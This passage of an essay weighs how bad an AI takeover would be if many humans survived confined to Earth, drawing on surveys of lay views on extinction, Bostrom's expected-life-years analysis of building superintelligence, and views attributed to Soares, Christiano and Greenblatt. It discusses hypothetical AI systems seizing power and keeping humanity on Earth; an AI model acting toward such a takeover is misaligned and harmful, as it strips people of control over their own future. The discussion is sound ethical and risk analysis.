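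That share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when the researchers told them that survivors would have a very long and much happier future. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad. This supports Soares's guess that people care more about the future after some thought. But people left alone on Earth might still have the long and happy future that the researchers described, since it didn't involve spreading across many galaxies.

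*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's main reasons for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. People confined to Earth could keep their books and have children, so most of these reasons would apply much less to confinement. When the researchers asked 251 Americans to rank eight goals for society, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People who rank preventing extinction that low seem unlikely to give up much for access to distant galaxies.

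How much someone prioritises people already alive can change what they think we should do about AI now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Suppose a woman expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,000 if it goes well. If she wanted only to maximise her expected years of life, and had to choose between building it now and never, she would accept up to a 96% chance that it killed her. If half of the bad outcomes instead left her under an AI that let her live out her 40 years, she would accept up to a 98% chance of a bad outcome.

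Bostrom's models also allow that waiting might make AI safer, and he doesn't endorse this way of counting as a complete moral view. Someone who shared Soares's concern for the whole future would reach a very different answer, because a long delay would lose a tiny fraction of the reachable universe, while a takeover would lose nearly all of it.

Some people who expect many humans to survive a takeover still think it would be a disaster. Christiano says he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilisation, not just about whether we die, and Greenblatt finds a takeover frightening whether or not it kills everyone. A participant in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* calls it a "serious and irreversible decision" that would probably be a mistake even without billions of deaths. People might accept a comfortable life on Earth when the AI took power, but their grandchildren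 could do nothing if they came to agree with Soares about the stars.
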